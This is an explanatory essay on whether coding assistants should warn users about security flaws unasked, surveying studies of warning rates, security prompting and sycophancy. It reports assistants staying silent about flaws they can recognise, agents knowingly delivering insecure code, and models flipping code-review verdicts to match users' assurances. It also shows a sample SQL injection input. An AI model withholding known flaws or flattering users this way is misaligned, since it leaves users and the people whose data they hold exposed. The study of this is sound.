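# Who Bears the Burden of Eliciting Honest Criticism from Coding Assistants

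## The question and the argument behind it

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes, edits or explains computer code. The simplest ones complete a line as a programmer types it. The most capable work as agents that plan a whole application, write it, run it and fix what breaks. Both kinds use large language models, which learn to generate text and code from very large collections of both. People who have never studied programming now use coding assistants to build software that others rely on.

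Code that runs can still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow. An assistant can write working code without mentioning such a flaw, then describe it accurately once the user asks whether the code is secure. Users who don't know to ask may never get the warning. We could teach users to ask, or change what assistants do when nobody asks.

### A name that changes the command

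Suppose someone new to programming runs a local club and wants a sign-up page. Visitors will type in their names, and the organiser will approve each one by hand. The organiser asks an assistant for a Python function that adds a new member's name to the club's database, with a mark to show that the member still needs approval. The assistant returns this:

```python
def add_member(con, name):
    con.execute(f"INSERT INTO members (name, approved) VALUES ('{name}', 0)")
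    con.commit()
```

It works. Programs give orders to a database in SQL, a language of short written commands, and this function builds its command by joining the visitor's name into the middle of the text. When Maya signs up, the database receives

```sql
INSERT INTO members (name, approved) VALUES ('Maya', 0)
```

and adds a row with her name and a zero, for "not approved". The apostrophes show the database where the name begins and ends. The organiser tries a few names, sees them all appear in the table, and publishes the page.

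Then a visitor types `Maya', 1) --` into the name box. The function joins the pieces as before, and the database receives

```sql
INSERT INTO members (name, approved) VALUES ('Maya', 1) --', 0)
```

The visitor's apostrophe ends the name early. The next characters finish the command with a 1 in place of the 0, so the visitor approves their own membership. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database skips. With a longer "name" of the same sort, a visitor could copy an entry from another table, such as someone's email address, into the list of members and read it there.

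Programmers call this SQL injection. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-89* defines the fault as letting outside input reach the database in a form that the database can interpret as SQL instead of ordinary data. The mistake is decades old and still ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025).

In the best-known form of the attack, the name contains a second command that deletes the whole table. That would fail here because Python's `execute` raises an error if it gets more than one statement. MITRE notes that some database servers run several commands in a row, so the same three lines could do more damage there.

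An honest visitor can also trigger the flaw. If a Ms O'Reilly signs up, the apostrophe in her name breaks the command and the page fails with a syntax error. Ordinary use might reveal the flaw only through an error like this, and the organiser can easily miss the clue. The organiser pastes the error message back to the assistant, gets a line that strips out apostrophes, and the error disappears. The database now holds the wrong name, and the code still builds its commands by joining text, so the flaw will matter again at the first field that has no apostrophes around it.

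The safe version is no longer than the unsafe one:

```python
def add_member(con, name):
    con.execute("INSERT INTO members (name, approved) VALUES (?, 0)", (name,))
    con.commit()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The programmer fixes all of the SQL first and supplies the name separately, as a value. According to OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit software security foundation, this order protects the database because it can always distinguish code from data, whatever a visitor types. The visitor who enters `Maya', 1) --` joins the waiting list with that whole text as their name. When the name is just `Maya`, both versions do the same thing, so the organiser's tests could not have revealed the difference.

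Suppose the organiser had added one sentence to the original request, saying that the names come from a public web page and asking the assistant to make sure nobody can use them to tamper with the database. That sentence is a security request, meaning that it asks the assistant for secure code or for a check of the code's security. An assistant that handles it well returns the version with the placeholder, perhaps with a line explaining why. The organiser could also have been vaguer ("is this secure?") or more exact ("use a parameterised query"). The exact wording requires most of the knowledge needed to spot the flaw unaided, while the vague wording requires only a suspicion that something might be wrong.

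The example adapts a task from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), which asked participants for a JavaScript function that adds a name and an age to a table called STUDENTS. One participant's assistant, which ran on OpenAI's early Codex model, answered with a query built by joining pieces of text, and the participant copied it into the editor. The case illustrates how such a flaw can end up in a user's code, but it does not measure how often a current assistant would make this mistake.

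Before assistants, learners often found the safe version in the manual. In the documentation for Python's *sqlite3*, the module that connects Python programs to this kind of database, the maintainers tell programmers always to use placeholders and show an unsafe query beside safe ones. Stepp (2015), in *SQLite, Python and SQL injection attacks*, a message to a mailing list for people learning Python, quoted an earlier form of that warning and admitted that he would have made the mistake if he had not read it. He had opened the page to look at the module and came across the warning by chance. Someone who gets the finished function from an assistant has little reason to open that page and may never see the warning unless the assistant passes it on.

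### Prompts, system prompts and defaults

The organiser's request is a prompt, the text a user gives the model to respond to. Perry and colleagues also use the term for a function definition, which the model completes by writing the body.

The model usually receives more than the user's words. The deployer, a company that builds the model into a product or a workplace, can put a system prompt before those words. This is a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation and that the user generally neither writes nor sees. The provider is the company that trained the model, and it is often also the deployer. Default behaviour is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the deployer has said otherwise, and it comes mostly from the provider's training.

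The organiser could type the sentence about tampering. Two other options require nothing of the organiser. The deployer could write something like it once, in the system prompt, for all of its customers, or the provider could train the model to behave as though the sentence were always there.

Behaving "as though the sentence were there" is ambiguous. The assistant might write the safe version without comment, which would be enough for the sign-up page. Or it might tell the user about the flaw, which is an unrequested warning if the user did not ask about security or quality. The assistant can't fix some flaws without consulting the user. One example is missing authorization, fourth on MITRE's list, where a program fails to check whether a person has permission to do what they are trying to do. The organiser knows whether anyone on the internet should be able to add a member to the club or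 only people with an invitation, but the assistant doesn't, so a good assistant has to raise the matter. In this debate, honest criticism means an accurate statement of the flaws that matter in a piece of code, including code the assistant wrote, whether or not the user will welcome it.

What the assistant tells the user matters most when the user never reads the code. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, named this way of working "vibe coding". The user describes what they want, accepts every change unread, and pastes error messages back in until the program works. Karpathy thought it was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Within weeks, Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying the term to any code written with AI help, which he considered a different thing. A year later he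 was less sure of the boundary, and in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported that vibe coding and his professional work with agents had started to converge. If such an experienced programmer is moving towards using code he has not read, unread code is no longer a sure sign of a beginner.

### Three kinds of experience

The word "beginner" is confusing in this debate because it conflates years of programming, knowledge of security, and the habit of asking assistants for checks, and a person can have plenty of one and almost none of another. Someone who has written video games for fifteen years may never have connected a public form to a database. A student with six months of Python may have spent one of those months on a security course. A shopkeeper who can't read code may end every session by asking the assistant what could go wrong,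 because a friend recommended it.

Researchers have begun to distinguish between programming experience, security knowledge and prompting for security. Perry and colleagues treat years of programming and attendance at a security class as separate variables in their statistical analysis. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed professional engineers and watched them work with an assistant. They separate knowing about security from prompting for it, because the same person can do one without the other, and they regard years of experience as a limited proxy for using AI securely.

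The distinction matters because "less experienced" can change its meaning halfway through an argument without anyone noticing, and this can easily happen in the argument for changing the default.

### The argument, step by step

Bappy and colleagues argue that current designs make security depend on each engineer's knowledge and prompting habits. The same argument can be extended to users in general.

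1. Coding assistants often leave flaws unmentioned unless the user asks.
2. Asking brings out more of the flaws.
3. Less experienced users ask less.
4. Less experienced users are also less able to catch the flaw themselves.
5. Therefore less experienced users are more exposed to flaws that nobody points out.
6. Therefore the default behaviour of coding assistants should change.

The first four premises are factual claims, and evidence could refute any of them. They lead to step 5 because, without outside help, the flaw in the sign-up page comes to light only if the assistant mentions it or the organiser spots it. Premises 1 to 3 make the assistant less likely to mention it to this organiser, and premise 4 makes the organiser less likely to spot it.

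But premise 3 is about a habit, and premise 4 is mainly about knowledge. Step 5 as stated follows only if the people who rarely ask are largely the same people who can't see the flaw. If the games programmer never asks and the shopkeeper always does, exposure will not closely match experience. It would then be more accurate to say that the exposed users are those who can't see the flaw and don't ask, however long they have been programming.

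The argument depends on premise 2 more than it seems to. If asking for criticism produced none, it would make no difference who asked, and premise 3 would be irrelevant. Premise 2 also implies that the assistant can find the flaw even when it doesn't mention it, so a different default could lead it to report the flaw unasked. But premise 2 supports the rival remedy equally well. If adding one sentence to a request is enough to bring the flaw out, perhaps the easiest remedy is to teach people that sentence.

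Step 5 compares less experienced users with more experienced users of the same assistants, not with people who write code unaided. Perry and colleagues did make the latter comparison and found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. An assistant could narrow the gap between novices and experts while leaving both worse off, or widen it while helping both.

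Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because step 5 describes only who bears a risk and step 6 is a claim that somebody should do something about it. The argument needs a further premise, roughly that changing the default would prevent enough harm to justify the drawbacks for all users, and that the companies that provide and deploy assistants ought to take on the task instead of leaving it to the person typing.

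People can reject either half of the argument. They might doubt that a new default would do more good than harm. The club organiser gains a good deal from a warning about SQL injection, but a biologist who keeps a private list of samples on her own laptop, and types in every name herself, gains very little from it. By the twentieth warning she may have stopped reading them, and so miss one that matters. Someone might also accept that a new default would help and still think that adults who publish software are responsible for learning what they are publishing, or that the company hosting the page should scan it for flaws.

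But the members whose email addresses are in the organiser's database are also at risk. They never wrote a prompt, and lessons in prompting can protect them only if the organiser happens to take one. If warnings are on by default, the biologist can still switch them off, provided the product lets her. The default decides only for people who never choose a setting, and if premises 3 and 4 are right, many of them are the users with whom the argument began.

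## How often assistants point out flaws without being asked

The club organiser could get a working function and no warning for several reasons. Premise 1 covers them all, but they call for different remedies.

### Four explanations for one silence

The assistant may have written the flaw itself, as it did in the sign-up page. It may be unable to recognise the flaw, whether in its own code or in code the organiser pasted in. It may leave the flaw out of its reply even though it would describe it correctly if asked. Or it may mention the flaw, then drop the point when the organiser answers that a friend has already checked the page. An assistant can also combine these, for example by writing a flaw it would recognise in a review, leaving it out of the reply, and backing down if the subject comes up later.

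The user can't tell these apart, but a researcher can:

| What happened | A test that would show it |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrote the flaw | Give it ordinary requests and check the code it returns |
| It can't recognise the flaw | Show it the flawed code, mixed with safe code, and ask for a security review |
| It can recognise the flaw but leaves it out | Count the warnings in ordinary replies, then ask for a review wherever there was none |
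| It backs down | Keep the code the same and change only what the user claims about it |

The review needs to include safe code because a reviewer that calls everything vulnerable will catch every flaw, but its warnings won't help anyone tell flawed code from safe code.

A new default or an instruction to speak up can bring out only flaws the assistant can recognise. To catch others, the organiser needs a better model or a separate scanning tool. If the assistant tends to back down, even a user who asks may not get an honest answer.

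### Flaws in code that users bring

Most research on assistants and security has examined only the code, not the text that accompanies it. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) examined whether GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 warn programmers about vulnerabilities in the code they ask about. The study used 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Each question included Python or JavaScript code in which CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of flaw, had found a vulnerability, but none mentioned security. The researchers gave every question to all three models and read the 900 answers to see which ones warned about the flaw.

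For half of the questions, someone on the site had mentioned security in a reply. The models had probably been trained on those questions, and perhaps on the replies. For the other half, nobody had mentioned security, and the researchers renamed variables in the code and added lines that do nothing, so that the models could rely less on memorization.

| Questions on which the model warned | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 |
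|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the site had raised security | 60 of 150 (40%) | 42 of 150 (28%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |
| Nobody had, and the code was in disguise | 25 of 150 (16.6%) | 19 of 150 (12.6%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 12.6% to 40%, though Claude 3's figure was slightly lower. The drop between the rows may not come from memory alone, because flaws that no human reader pointed out may also be harder to spot.

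One question came from a user with a text file of web addresses, one to a line, and a script that fetched each address and saved the result. Every saved address ended in a stray `%0A`, and the user wanted to know why. The script fetched the pages with this line:

```python
response = requests.get(a, timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)
```

The `%0A` is the line break at the end of each line in the file, which the script was sending as part of the address. All three models explained this and suggested removing it with `strip()`. None of them mentioned `verify=False`, which is on the same line that needed fixing. This setting turns off the check that the script has reached the real website, so someone who controls the network, in a café for example, can read what passes between the script and the site or send back a page of their own.

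The models warned about some flaws more often than others. They did so in about 31% of the cases where a program wrote sensitive information to a log file, about 30% of those with a password or key in the code itself, and 14% of those with debugging features left on. They almost never mentioned path traversal, in which a visitor supplies a file name that leads out of the intended folder, but the sample contained few examples of it.

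When the models did warn, they usually explained the cause of the problem. They did so in 91% to 95% of their warnings on the first set of questions, compared with 82% for the human replies. Such specific warnings may be unusual in ordinary use, however. Sajadi and colleagues also searched 3,794 conversations that people had shared publicly by October 2023 and found 102 technical ones that touched on security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, mostly with general reminders, and the user took it up in 14.

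The researchers then ran a small test of why the models had not warned users. They took 50 questions on which none of the models had warned, added the words "Address security vulnerabilities", and gave them to GPT-4 again. It now warned on 19 of the 25 familiar questions, so in most of those cases it had been able to recognise the flaw but had not mentioned it. It warned on only 6 of the 25 disguised questions. It may have been unable to find the other flaws, although adding three words is a weak test of what a model can find. When the researchers added CodeQL's description of each flaw to the disguised questions, GPT-4 addressed 20 of the 25, which suggests that it had much more trouble finding the flaws than discussing them.

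All three models are more than two years old, so these rates are now history.

### Flaws the assistant wrote itself

The closest later count is a by-product of *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, in which Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an assistant stores a user's careless habit and applies it in later conversations. For comparison, they switched the memory off and gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 Python tasks, three times each. They tested the code, then checked every vulnerable answer for a warning. A comment in the code counted if it named a specific risk.

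ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, produced vulnerable code in 53% of its answers and warned about the vulnerability in 22% of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced vulnerable code in 55% of its answers and warned in 13.9% of those. So about 41% of ChatGPT's answers and 47% of Gemini's contained a vulnerability without any warning. The tasks come from a collection designed to invite flaws, so everyday requests should produce fewer. Gemini's warning rate also varied between runs, and was 25.2% in a second run without memory in the same paper.

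Chen and colleagues ran these tests in July and August 2025. In spring 2026 they tested the code of two newer models, Qwen 3.5 Plus and Grok 4.2, but they counted warnings only for the older pair. Nobody seems to have published such a count for the leading models of late 2026. Premise 1 therefore has direct support up to summer 2025 and indirect support after that.

### How much flawed code current models write

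The missing count matters much more because current models still write flawed code. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* summarises a July 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, initiated and paid for the work, but an independent research organisation chose the models and tests and drew the conclusions. The four models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time. According to Checkmarx, only 24% to 36% of that working code was secure.

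Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, gives the same 24% to 36% as a share of all answers, including those that didn't work. On either reading, more than half of the working code contained the flaw the task was designed to expose. The researcher, Ilya Kabanov, used 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks. One of them was used to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, when models solved only 44% to 61% of the tasks. Since then, models have become much better at writing code that works, but the security of that code hasn't improved as much.

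The other benchmark, SusVibes, resembles the way people use agents. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a real software project and asks for a feature with a history of security problems. In the paper's tests, 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure. The paper describes the tasks as free of security guidance, but the example in its conference presentation asks for a "secure" method of copying a project, so not every result shows what an agent does when nobody mentions security.

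A broader test in October, using prompts that didn't ask for secure code, found some progress. Veracode (2026), another company that sells security tools, reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the top score of 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the previous average as 56% and breaks the new one down by type of flaw. Vonk also points out that Veracode didn't say in its announcements how many tasks each figure is based on.

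The 18 models avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of the relevant tasks, so an assistant would probably no longer give the organiser the unsafe function. But they avoided cross-site scripting in only 18%. This flaw occurs when a page displays a visitor's text without making it harmless, which lets the visitor plant a script that runs in other people's browsers. If the organiser next asks for a page that lists the new members by name, the assistant will probably leave it open to this attack, judging by these figures.

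Veracode's results show that *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the field, is too sweeping when it states that generated code takes the insecure option unless developers specify their security constraints. The survey's explanation for the flaws that remain is more convincing: models learn to produce code that runs and does what the request literally asks, and most requests don't mention security.

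Companies can change such habits one at a time. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave the same 81 prompts to seven older assistants. The most common mistake was leaving a web application in debug mode, a testing setting that can let a stranger run code on the server. Amazon's CodeWhisperer never made this mistake, so its users didn't need a warning about it. The researchers suggested that Amazon had ruled it out by design.

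However, none of these tests counts warnings, so an assistant that wrote a flawed page and described the flaw underneath would get the same score as one that wrote the same page without mentioning the flaw.

### When the user sounds sure

An assistant might also fail to report a flaw because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. In a code review, a sycophantic assistant would change its verdict on the same code to match the user's opinion.

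In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026) tested whether a user's assurances change a model's judgments about "code smells". These are signs of poor design, such as an overlong function, that make a program harder to maintain but aren't vulnerabilities. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, judged 700 samples with a neutral prompt, then again after the user had vouched for the code. In one version, the user claimed to be "100% confident" that the code was clean. In another, the user claimed that it had passed an automated check with no warnings. Between 38% and 73% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model, the smell and the claim.

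Those numbers overstate the sycophancy. Each biased prompt also told the model which verdict to give, so the experiment can't separate sycophancy from obedience. Some of the flips also weren't mistakes. For one smell, Qwen flipped on 72.57% of the samples under each of the three claims tested and found none of the real cases, so it was probably answering "none" every time. If so, it had flagged nearly three-quarters of the samples under the neutral prompt, although only about 18% of the collection had a smell, so many of the flips removed false alarms.

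The real code smells that the models missed are better evidence. When the prompt said the code had passed an automated check, Llama caught 4% of the overlong functions. When the researchers told it to treat the user's comment as unverified and to list its evidence before deciding, it caught 56%. Llama could evidently recognise many of the overlong functions it had missed under the first prompt.

For vulnerabilities and larger models, the closest evidence is about the effect of context in general. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed eight models the same code in different contexts, varying details such as the supposed author, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier scan. All eight models' verdicts shifted. The wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), compared with 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author. Asking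 the model to verify that the code met security standards, instead of asking it to identify threats, was enough to make a prompt reassuring.

Alarming context made the models flag more code as vulnerable, but the increase was nearly the same for safe code as for vulnerable code, so they were no better as reviewers. They also often called a program vulnerable without identifying the actual flaw. This makes it harder to distinguish failing to recognise a flaw from leaving it out. A model can have some indication that code is unsafe and still report nothing until prompted, and the surrounding words change how much prompting it needs.

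*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an experiment on 100 samples in which misleading comments inside the code had no significant effect on the most advanced models. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini warned users more often when the prompt stated a preference for an insecure method "for ease of debugging". ChatGPT warned in 67.4% of its vulnerable answers, compared with 22% without the stated preference, and Gemini in 57.5%, compared with 13.9%. Both assistants still produced vulnerable code in more than 60% of cases.

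The stated preference may have drawn attention to the danger, since it named the dangerous method. If a user knows enough to ask for certificate checks to be turned off, the assistant may well explain why that is risky. The club organiser has no opinion about how the function should build its SQL, so the request names no method for the assistant to object to.

These experiments all present the user's claim, or the other cue, before the model gives its verdict, so they don't test whether an assistant would raise a flaw and then withdraw it after an objection. To measure how often current models do this, researchers would have to continue the conversation after the verdict.

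### Inability or default behaviour?

GPT-4 didn't point out flaws in disguised code, apparently largely because it couldn't detect them. That explanation no longer works for the best current models and the more familiar flaws. Shahriar and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them high-severity. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes tools built on language models that increasingly find unknown flaws in programs already reviewed by human experts or subjected to heavy automated testing.

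In that work, people asked the models to look for flaws. A model that finds a subtle flaw in Firefox when asked might still miss a simple one while building a sign-up page, because no one has asked it to look. Tests in which a model reviews its own work are closer to the organiser's situation.

Morkonda and colleagues used GPT-4o to search code from seven assistants, including GPT-4o itself, for six kinds of flaw that CodeQL had missed. So it also reviewed its own answers, where it found six cases of SQL injection and 30 of poorly protected passwords or other credentials. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot likewise corrected its misuse of security functions when researchers asked for a review at the end of the same chat.

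In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used a program that searches for inputs that trigger a fault, to prove that flaws in model-written code were real. They then returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the five models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (79%) as vulnerable. This result probably overstates their ability to spot flaws, because the test contained no safe programs and so couldn't expose a model that calls every program vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind the analysis tool. They had told the models to write the code without commentary, so the models can't be blamed for giving no warning at that stage.

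Those are mostly older models. Lagonsin reports that the current models in the July test could often name the right defence when Kabanov asked for it directly, but failed to use it in their code. In several cases, a model described the exact defence in its planning notes, the text it produces before the final code, and then wrote a vulnerable version. Several cases can't establish how often this happens, but they show that an inability to identify the defence didn't cause those particular flaws, because the model had described it minutes or seconds earlier in the same task.

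Kabanov's cases also show that changing the default may require more than getting a model to use a skill it already has. On tasks set in real projects, a plain request to follow good security practice raised the share of secure, working code by only 1 to 8 percentage points. But a model that fails to write safe code may still be able to report unsafe code if something makes it review its work.

When a leading model today says nothing about SQL injection or a disabled certificate check, its default behaviour is a much more likely reason than inability. This explanation is less certain for flaws that depend on what a program is meant to do. Shahriar and colleagues found that context swayed verdicts 1.3 to 2 times as much for flaws that require reasoning about meaning as for flaws with a recognisable pattern. To spot missing authorization in the club example, even a perfect reviewer would have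 to ask the organiser who may join.

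## What changes when the user asks for security

Premise 2 is that asking reveals more of the flaws. The organiser could ask the assistant to check existing code. Tests in which models reviewed code, including their own, suggest that this often works. The organiser could also ask for secure code from the start. If that succeeds, the assistant never writes the flaw and has nothing to warn about, so most experiments on such requests just count the flaws in the code.

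### One paragraph, 400 applications

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested how one paragraph of security requirements affects the complete web applications that coding agents build. Andročec wrote 100 specifications, ranging from small single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user, and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. Each agent built every application twice, from prompts that were identical except that one included the security paragraph. Andročec then ran the same automatic scanners on all 400 applications.

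The scanners reported about 20 findings per application for both agents without the paragraph, and about 13 for Claude Code and 14 for Codex with it. After adjusting for application complexity and programming language, Andročec estimated a rate ratio of 0.65.

A rate ratio is the expected number of findings with the paragraph divided by the expected number without it. A ratio of 1 means the paragraph made no difference. At 0.65, an application that would have had 20 findings has 13. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.60 to 0.71, so those 20 findings might fall to 12 or only to about 14. The whole interval is well below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. The estimated reduction was 35% for Claude Code and 31% for Codex, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

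The number of findings fell by a third, but the danger may have fallen by more or less than that. Andročec set aside 832 findings as likely false alarms but didn't check whether anyone could exploit the remaining 6,721. The count also weights every finding equally, and most of the reduction came from fairly minor problems such as cookie settings, overly detailed error messages and missing security headers (instructions a site sends to the visitor's browser). Still, high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell even more steeply, from 103 to 54.

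The experiment had no control paragraph of the same length on another subject, so it can't separate the effect of the security requirements from that of a longer and more demanding prompt. The security paragraph seemed to help less with complex applications, where the estimated cut was 26% to 30%, than with simpler ones, where it was about 40%, but the data don't firmly establish this difference.

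### More packages, more known flaws

One of the 100 specifications describes a page where visitors type their name and receive a greeting. It needs no database and has no user accounts. Andročec used the same security paragraph for every application, so even here the agents had instructions to protect database queries, hash passwords and stop users from reaching each other's records.

The agents often treated security requirements as features to build. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users, accounts or sessions. Of the 38 applications built with the security paragraph, 36 included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of the 38 built without it.

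These packages are dependencies, code written by other people that an application installs and relies on. The paragraph roughly doubled their number, from about three per application to more than six. Scanners check dependencies against public advisories about known vulnerabilities, and the number of high-severity advisories rose from 198 to 344. This increase outweighed the improvement in the applications' own code, so total high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398.

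The advisory count exaggerates the danger, since an application may never use the vulnerable part of a package. The number of advisories per package also stayed about the same or fell slightly, depending on how Andročec averaged it, so the agents were choosing more packages rather than worse ones.

Three packages accounted for all the advisories that came only from newly added packages. One was `bcrypt`, which many agents installed to meet the requirement for password hashing. Other packages do the same job without the build tools that triggered the advisories. All 67 applications that used at least one of the three packages had high-severity advisories, and the 12 that used only alternatives had none. The agents chose their own packages, so the comparison isn't a proper experiment, but it suggests that a user could avoid much of the problem by naming the right packages, which takes even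 more knowledge than asking for password hashing.

An earlier and much smaller study had more encouraging results. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code build six applications with and without a similar list of requirements, then reviewed every finding by hand. The plain versions had 51 confirmed findings and the security versions 24. All 13 findings rated high or critical were in the plain versions. Andročec concluded that asking for security might reduce the most serious kinds of weakness in an application.

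The larger study revises that conclusion because of the dependencies, which the pilot's scan had cleared in all 12 programs. The two studies agree about the applications' own code, but only the pilot proved that some of the flaws were real. In one plain version, Andročec manually used a secret key written into the code to forge login tokens and take over accounts, an attack that no scanner had demonstrated.

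### The knowledge inside the request

The club organiser could not have written Andročec's paragraph, which lists specific defences. They include parameterised queries, the placeholder method that fixes the sign-up page, and salted password hashing, which stores passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. The list also includes protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command to yours. Someone who can list these defences already knows much of what the agent might otherwise leave out.

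Once an expert has written the paragraph, however, anyone can paste it. The organiser then needs to know only that such a text exists and that a club sign-up page needs it. Even that may be too much to expect, as few users make such requests. But if one unchanged text helps with 100 different applications, a company could put it in the system prompt. Andročec similarly recommends that organisations include the requirements in their prompt templates and agents' configuration files.

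Andročec also recommends fitting the pasted requirements to the application, which would have kept the login package out of the greeting page, but the organiser may not know which ones to delete. No pasted text can determine who may join the club, either. The pasted paragraph requires proper access control, but the agents in the experiment had no user to question, so they had to guess.

### Does "make it secure" work?

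A vague request requires much less of the user. *Enhancing Security of AI-Based Code Synthesis with GitHub Copilot* (Res, Smrčka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes warnings about the particular task, which a user needs some expertise to write, from general text that anyone can add. The general text told Copilot that it was a security specialist who never writes vulnerable code. The researchers tested their methods on only five functions, so later, larger studies are better evidence of which kind of request works.

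Those results look discouraging at first. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, gave five models from 2024 the same 200 tasks in four programming languages, using four prompts:

- the task alone;
- the task with a request to write secure code;
- instructions to work step by step, consider security and review the code line by line;
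- the same instructions with a list of weaknesses relevant to the task.

Each prompt produced 4,000 programs. Across the four languages, a scanner reported 202 vulnerabilities with the task alone, 241 with the vague request, 228 with the step-by-step instructions, and 258 with the instructions and the list. None of the prompts led to a statistically significant reduction.

Part of the increase came from longer programs. The most specific prompt produced 19% more code and 28% more vulnerabilities than the plain prompt, which gave only the task. The study also left little room for prompts to reduce vulnerabilities, because many tasks were sorting or searching exercises, and even the plain prompt produced only about one reported vulnerability per 20 programs.

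*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 392 tasks that each require a complete server program. The researchers checked whether each program worked and then attacked it. They compared a prompt with no security reminder, one with a generic reminder to follow security best practices, and one that warned the model about every vulnerability the attacks would target. They call the last prompt unrealistic because a developer would rarely know all those vulnerabilities in advance.

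The generic reminder considerably improved the results of the three reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. It made no significant difference to the others. All five models that Kharma and colleagues tested were older, non-reasoning models, and three of them also appear in BaxBench, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

Newer models appear to need less help. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites published BaxBench results in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote working and secure programs for 56.1% of tasks with no reminder, 66.1% with the generic reminder and 68.6% with the full list of vulnerabilities. The generic reminder, which doesn't require the user to know the vulnerabilities in advance, produced four-fifths of the improvement that the full list did.

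Farinha's explanation is that a model can fail either because it can't build a defence or because it wasn't told that the defence was required. If only the requirement is missing, a capable model can work out many of the details once someone mentions security. On some BaxBench tasks, too, reminders turned mostly insecure results into almost entirely secure ones.

### "Ready for production"

An even vaguer request did surprisingly well in an experiment based on real applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 applications that people had built almost entirely with AI agents and put online, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. In more than half of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, the code broke a security rule that the user's request hadn't spelled out.

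The researchers then chose 70 of these vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each task three times in each of eight setups, for a total of 1,680 runs. An earlier version of the paper, which Andročec cites, reported 360 runs. None of the prompts revealed which flaw the researchers were looking for.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra received a short, non-expert request, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. When the prompt also said the result should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0%. Giving the agent a reusable set of security instructions lowered it about as much, to 11.9%. Asking for well-structured code (22.9%) or telling the agent to review its changes (23.8%) made little difference.

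The flaw returned much more often, in 45.7% of runs, when the prompt gave detailed technical instructions. Deng and colleagues concluded from records of the agents' work that the agents had followed the instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. An experienced programmer who specifies the design but forgets to mention security could therefore get a worse result than a beginner who asks for something ready for production.

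The small effect of "review your changes" seems to contradict *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that security weaknesses fell most when the model criticised its own code and then revised it. But that method makes criticism a separate step. "Review your changes", added to the end of a feature request with no mention of security, may prompt only a quick check that the feature works.

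Deng and colleagues checked each run only for the original flaw, so a run that avoided it could still contain others. Outcomes also varied by chance, and in 22% of cases three identical attempts at the same task gave different results. A good request improves the odds, but the same words can produce a safe application for one person and an unsafe one for another.

The experiment also provides newer evidence of how often agents stay silent about a flaw. In 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the record showed that the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. In the other 79%, the researchers found no such acknowledgement, so the user presumably received no warning about that flaw. These figures combine all eight setups, including those that asked for better work.

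The three tests that allow a comparison between vague and specific requests measure different things, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Test | What the researchers counted | No request | Vague request | Specific request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
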